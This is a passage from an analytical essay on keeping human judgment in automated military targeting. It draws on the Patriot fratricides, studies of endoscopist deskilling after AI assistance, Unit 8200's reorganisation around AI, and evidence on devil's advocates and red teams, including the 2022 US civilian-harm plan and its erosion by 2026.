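The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while their radar display showed a missile coming directly at them. They had little other information to check the display against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

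After this, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire. As the Patriot missile neared the false track's location, its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

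The British inquiry attributed the Tornado shootdown to many causes, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, airspace planning and the faulty transponder. It noted that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. For the F/A-18, a US Army board recommended that a general should reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do, and the board was judging with hindsight. The director's case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. It is unclear whether he received the reprimand.

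Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and failed to prepare its crews to oversee it. The Army's own board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. This is better evidence that operators never learned the skills than that they lost them. Even an expert might have fired at the Tornado, given a silent transponder, missing codes and a minute to decide. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot shootdowns and other cases to flaws in how the military acquires and develops software. Hawley partly agrees, since he complains that the Pentagon tests how people use a system only when it is nearly finished and hard to change.

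The Army later taught Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not made their training substantially longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Crews made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". He still supports using the automatic mode against a large missile attack, in which operators who intervened too often could be overwhelmed.

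### The Polish colonoscopy study

Hawley's account doesn't compare the same operators' performance before and after they began relying on automation. The strongest comparison of that kind comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used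 to the software.

Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. After its introduction, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found growths in about 39 more patients. The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

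The researchers did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so something other than the use of AI may have caused the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI in the second. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

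Doctors using the software found growths in 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload, rather than lost skill, could explain why the rates with and without the software were both lower than before. Doctors who had come to rely on the software might also have done worse even when using it.

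The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to settle this.

Doctors with decades of experience seem more likely to have changed their habits in three months than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a machine's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps. If doctors had started waiting for the marks, their attention might recover once they stopped using the software.

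### A Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three consecutive phases, before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

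| Share of procedures in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas or cancers) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the software than before using it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The adjusted odds in Poland fell by 31 percent, which is outside that interval, so a lasting fall of that size appears unlikely among the experienced Norwegians.

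The Polish and Norwegian studies shared a researcher, Yuichi Mori, but measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary, which would reconcile the two results. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas.

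The software had not improved the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, and they may have paid it little attention, so their results don't show that people who depend on software keep their skills. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, but they also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All seven had performed at least 100 procedures before the trial, so none had learned colonoscopy entirely with AI. An analyst who joins a unit that already uses the software may never have done the work without it.

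Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though three years of ordinary learning could have masked a loss. The evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a recent review, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study, and another recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes the findings as inconsistent.

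Even a temporary loss of skill would matter to a reviewer who uses targeting software every day, because she is in the same position as the Polish doctors, whose detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a reviewer used to catch 80 of every 100 wrong nominations and her rate fell by the same proportion, she would catch about 63, and the number she passed would rise from 20 to 37. This is only an illustration, since the proportion comes from a different job, but it shows that a modest loss of skill can nearly double the errors a good reviewer lets through.

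### Engineers and linguists in Unit 8200

There are no measurements of lost skill in targeting intelligence, only testimony. The most detailed testimony is about Unit 8200, which reorganised around data science under Yossi Sariel, its commander from 2021. In a book he wrote under a pen name before taking command, Sariel predicted that technology could, within five years, replace 80 percent of intelligence analysts specialising in foreign languages.

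By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60 percent of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier, a person familiar with the unit told The Washington Post. Besides cutting Arabic specialists, the unit removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining, three people said. But two people told the newspaper that an internal audit had found one language program less accurate than a human officer would have been.

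The reorganisation also reportedly changed how analysts raised doubts. Low-level analysts had been able to bypass their immediate superiors and warn senior commanders. Two former senior leaders said the emphasis on technology eroded this "culture of warning" and that this was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel. An analyst who had found Hamas's attack plan, apparently the woman known as V., could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

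V.'s case is poor evidence of lost skill, because she had the skill and used it. It suggests that the unit became worse at listening to its best analysts, which may eventually make them harder to keep or replace. The former leaders may also have wanted to blame a successor's policy for a disaster that had many causes. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate.

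None of these people measured what analysts could do before and after the reorganisation. Unit 8200 could test this by asking analysts hired in each period to interpret the same recorded calls without software. No armed force appears to have published such a test, and there seems to be no public evidence on whether American target developers who learned their job on Maven can build a target without it. Shanahan's complaint that he could barely find people for targeting work in 2017 suggests that the American shortage began before Maven could have caused it.

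### What automation might free analysts to do

Losing one skill may be acceptable if people gain a more useful one. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning every frame may do better at exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

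Automation could give targeting analysts more time to check each target. Before the new software, Israeli analysts worked slowly because they had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and they sometimes had more intercepted messages than they could handle. If software searched the messages, an analyst could use the time to find out who now lives in a building listed as a target. But this works only if her superiors let her use the time that way. In the accounts of Lavender, the army used the software's speed to approve more targets rather than to examine each one more carefully.

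Manual work also failed at Minab, although the analyst who noticed the changes there was skilled enough. Retraining every analyst to work without software would not have linked that analyst's remark to the database.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the software switched off, and separate audits of how people perform with and without it. A targeting unit could do the same by having analysts build some target folders from original footage and recordings before seeing the software's proposals. This would take time from other work, and Hawley warns that routine exercises do not always develop the skills people need in extreme situations. The exercises would therefore need to include kinds of error the analysts had not seen before.

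## Tests of devil's advocates and red teams

An analyst skilled enough to find an error still has to report it, which can be risky for her. An organisation can try to remove that risk by making objection part of someone's job, as it does with devil's advocates and red teams, so that superiors have less reason to resent that person for disagreeing. Researchers have tested devil's advocates in experiments, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit of them after the 1973 war, and in 2022 the Pentagon planned to put red teams into targeting.

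### Assigned and sincere dissent

Business researchers have compared three ways of preparing a decision. In the expert approach, staff analyse the problem and recommend a plan. Devil's advocacy adds a critic who attacks the plan, and dialectical inquiry adds a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. When software nominates targets, the process follows the expert approach, with the software doing some of the analysis and recommending.

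In a typical experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants read about a company, received devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or the expert approach in writing or on video, and then proposed strategies for the company. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Charles Schwenk pooled such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, by Valacich and Schwenk, later summarised the research as showing that groups perform better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with the expert approach.

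In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans. A company choosing a strategy can usually accept the delay, as can a targeting cell reviewing a farm building, but an air-defence crew can't.

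These experiments are also weak evidence about factual errors. Researchers judged the plans by the quality of their assumptions and recommendations, because a business case has no correct answer to check them against. The farm building, by contrast, is either a weapons store or a home, and a critic who makes the group think harder about it will improve the decision only if somebody then looks for a recent photograph.

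Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. In one of their experiments, described in Spirituality & Health (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two other people also favoured a low award. In some groups another person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for B, so only the participants' beliefs about B differed. Participants who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

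Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters because people don't know what the advocate believes. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the position he had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed what he was arguing, which suggests that being assigned to argue a position makes dissent less effective.

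One reason, Nemeth suggested in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single challenger frees others to disagree with a majority, even if the challenger is wrong. In targeting, one agency's nonconcur vote might have that effect on the other three.

A red team's formal objection may therefore persuade a commander less than the same objection from an analyst who plainly believes it. But the participants in the compensation experiment heard identical arguments, whereas a red team may find new facts, such as a photograph of children in the yard. A commander has no good reason to discount the photograph just because the team was assigned to look for such things.

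Assigned dissent has another advantage, which these experiments did not measure, because it happens every time. As an invented example, suppose analysts privately doubt 100 nominations that really are wrong. If sincere objections persuade commanders 40 percent of the time, but fear keeps three in four analysts silent, the objections stop 10 wrongful strikes. A devil's advocate who challenges all 100 and succeeds only 15 percent of the time stops 15. If the organisation made objecting safe enough for half the analysts to speak, they would stop 20.

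### Israel's review department

Israel appointed official dissenters after the surprise attack of 1973. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), one perceived cause of the intelligence failure was the dominance of military intelligence over other agencies. The government responded by letting new analytic departments in the Mossad and the Shin Bet send their own estimates and raw intelligence directly to political leaders. Military intelligence also created a small review department to challenge its own assessments. The department is known as Other Opinion, the Devil's Advocate Unit or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite seems likely".

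Before the attack of 7 October 2023, the unit's head disputed the prevailing belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made this argument in notes on 21 and 26 September, at military intelligence's annual assessment session on 26 September, and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on 27 September.

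The unit head says the notes went to all the decision-makers in the military and the political leadership, whom few junior analysts could hope to reach. V., the Unit 8200 analyst, had evidence of Hamas's rehearsals, but The Jerusalem Post reports that her superior never passed her warnings to the top of military intelligence or to political leaders. The quoted parts of the unit head's letter contain only an argument about Hamas's motives. If he had not seen V.'s evidence, he made his case to the decision-makers without the best evidence available.

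His account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had given warning. But he named dates and meetings, so the recipients could easily contradict him if he had invented them. He was right that a confrontation was coming soon, but his reported argument was less specific than V.'s and would not have led the army to expect an invasion of border communities.

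The National Institute for Public Policy considers the unit to have been irrelevant by October 2023, after military intelligence had spent years reducing the number of officers in the unit and lowering its commander's rank. As with the American military lawyers, lower rank may have meant less access to senior meetings. It is harder to show that a larger unit with a more senior commander would have changed anyone's mind. The army published the findings of its internal review in February 2025, but the Hoover Institution (2025) judged that the process of learning lessons had only just begun. Dozens of intelligence reservists have since complained to Israel's State Comptroller that rigid adherence to old concepts still stifles dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

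A unit that exists to disagree also has a problem that more staff can't solve. If readers know that it will object to everything, its objection gives them no reason to think that a particular conclusion is wrong. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of error after an objection = odds before × (chance of an objection if wrong ÷ chance of an objection if right)

Suppose 10 percent of nominations are wrong, and a reviewer objects to 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, she objects to 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so a nomination she objects to has a 57 percent chance of being wrong. If an advocate has to object to every nomination, that chance stays at 10 percent. A commander can then reasonably ignore the objection itself and should consider only the evidence the advocate brings. This may be part of why people in Nemeth's experiments discounted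 assigned dissent.

Nobody has published how often the Israeli unit's earlier warnings were wrong, so outsiders can't calculate how seriously readers should have taken its September notes.

### The American plan of 2022

The Department of Defense adopted its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) after news reports about mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to Just Security. The fifth of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce the misidentification of targets. The department acknowledged that such errors could result from cognitive biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits an existing conclusion.

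The department told its combatant commands, which run American operations, to train staff about these biases before deployment. Each command also had to publish a policy on positive identification, covering which sources staff could use to identify a target and how certain they had to be of its location and function. For the farm building, such a policy might have required more than an old database entry to establish that it stored weapons.

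Each command was also to develop red-team procedures covering the whole targeting process. The department described a red team as an independent group of trained staff who would consider a plan from the perspective of adversaries, civilians and others, and could serve as a "devil's advocate". It wanted two red-team posts at each of eight commands from fiscal year 2023. In the long term it expected four at every combatant command and four at each subordinate headquarters responsible for strikes. The Army was to run a school for red-team staff.

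The department defined these teams as "decision-support" staff and did not give them the power to block a target. A commander who heard a red team's objection could still go ahead, as he could after a vote of nonconcur. There is a reasonable case for this, because the commander is legally responsible for the attack and has to weigh the danger to his own troops. But a red team's influence then depends on whether he wants to hear from it.

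Other parts of the plan might have helped a red team find evidence. Small civilian-environment teams were to study where people lived and what services they depended on, using intelligence, public sources and information from civil society. The teams would eventually include an engineer and an urban planner. The department also ordered officials to add information about civilians to the MIDB target database in fiscal year 2023. That was before the cuts that began in 2025, so the cuts can't fully explain why the Minab entry was still wrong in 2026.

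### What remained by 2026

Some of the plan took effect. In a review dated 13 May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had reopened a red-team school and held a six-week course in the autumn of 2023. Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. By February 2025 the inspector general considered the objective on misidentification partially complete.

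The inspector general complained that the Joint Staff had not set standard levels of confidence for positive identification. The Joint Staff answered that the action in question only required it to standardise the terms for certainty, and the wording of the plan supports this. But without a required level, standard terms are of limited use to anyone trying to reject a target. A red team might persuade everyone that confidence in a target is "moderate" and still have no rule under which moderate confidence is too low.

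In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major cuts. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but staff acted as though he had. An official at one command told the inspector general that by March 2025 the command had largely given up its staff and duties for protecting civilians. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

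According to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting, about 200 people once worked on preventing and investigating civilian harm, and the administration eliminated around 90 percent of this work, leaving most commands with no more than one adviser. Central Command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Reader Supported News's *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* gives almost the same figures from people familiar with the matter, who may also be ProPublica's sources. Most of the 200 were not red-teamers, so the figures overstate the loss of people who challenged targets. In an April letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators made the more directly relevant claim that the department had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets for strikes.

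The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the department to maintain, still exists. Its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, a former official there, told the site that the remaining staff have no information about operations. If so, they can write guidance but cannot question a particular target, because they don't know what the targets are.

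The department disputes that it is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that appointing an official doesn't satisfy the law, which also requires that official to oversee compliance. Colby saw no need for a compliance plan, but thought the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and said both were under review. The Joint Staff attributed the loss of red-team training to funding constraints and said it was exploring replacement courses with the University at Albany.

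Critics disagreed about the report. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, relied on it when he told the Army's leader that the department was violating the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Neither the report nor these critics showed that a red team had stopped a wrongful strike, or would have with more money. The inspector general's counts of policies, courses and posts show whether a command could challenge its targets but not whether it did.

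### Three kinds of challenge compared

Organised dissent protects the individual dissenter fairly well. There appear to be no reports that the head of the Israeli unit was punished. But both armed forces weakened the office itself by reducing its rank, staff or funding, which they could do without overruling any particular objection.

| | Advocates in experiments | Israeli review department | American red teams, as planned |
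|---|---|---|---|
| When they object | Before the group decides | While leaders hold an established view | Throughout targeting, sometimes as a set step |
| Access to raw evidence | The same case material as the group | Unclear; its reported argument in September 2023 was strategic | No guarantee in the objective on misidentification |
| Power | Persuasion | Advice to senior leaders | Advice to the commander |
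| Volume | One case at a time | Two notes and two talks in a week | Two people per command, later four |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with machine nominations. The department described its plan as suitable for high-intensity war as well as counterterrorism, and in 2024 it received a study on applying the plan to such a war, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). But if a command's four red-teamers had each worked 12 hours a day during the 96 hours in which American forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran, they would have had just under six minutes per target, with no time left to argue with anyone. They could have started on the fixed sites months earlier, but software can keep adding targets after a war begins.

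If they checked only a sample, they could examine each target in it properly. At half an hour each, the same four people could check about 380 targets, or 19 percent of the total. Even if they caught every error in the sample, removing only those targets would leave about four-fifths of all the errors in place. Manufacturers make better use of small samples through acceptance sampling, in which inspectors who find a fault can send back the whole batch.

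Suppose a red team checks 40 randomly chosen targets from each batch of 200 and returns the batch if it finds a wrong one. The table assumes the team recognises every wrong target it checks.

| Wrong targets in a batch of 200 | Chance that the batch goes back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

If the team recognises only half of the wrong targets, the last figure falls to about 65 percent. The method still gives whoever made the list a strong reason to check it first, because one error can delay all 200 targets. It also requires the team to have the power to hold back the list, which American red teams never had. A team that can only advise would have to persuade a commander to hold back perhaps 190 real targets because of one mistake. He might reasonably refuse while his troops were under attack, but refusal would be much harder to justify for planned strikes on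 fixed sites.

The team could also choose its sample by risk, for instance by taking more old records and more buildings near housing. It should still pick some of the sample at random, because if it looks only where the software or the database shows a warning, it will miss errors that produce none.

Audits happen after a strike, too late to save the people it killed, but they can correct a faulty record or rule before the next one. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, selects its targets. Auditors could in principle read every file on those strikes, which would be far harder for the Iran campaign.

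A small red team would probably be most useful if it challenged the decisions that produce the nominations. For Lavender, these included the loose definition of a "Hamas operative" and the accepted error rate. A team that reviews a few assessments a month has time to question a definition or a threshold, and a successful objection could remove hundreds of wrong nominations before an analyst sees them. This would not have helped with the Minab school, where the error was in a single record.

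No armed force appears to have published an evaluation of a red team that reviews machine nominations. Researchers could run such a test in an exercise, without risk to civilians, by planting known errors in several target lists and giving only some of the lists to a red team. They would need to count the real targets the red team wrongly challenged as well as the errors it caught. They should also record what the commander did after each objection, since a red team could find every error without changing the commander's decisions.
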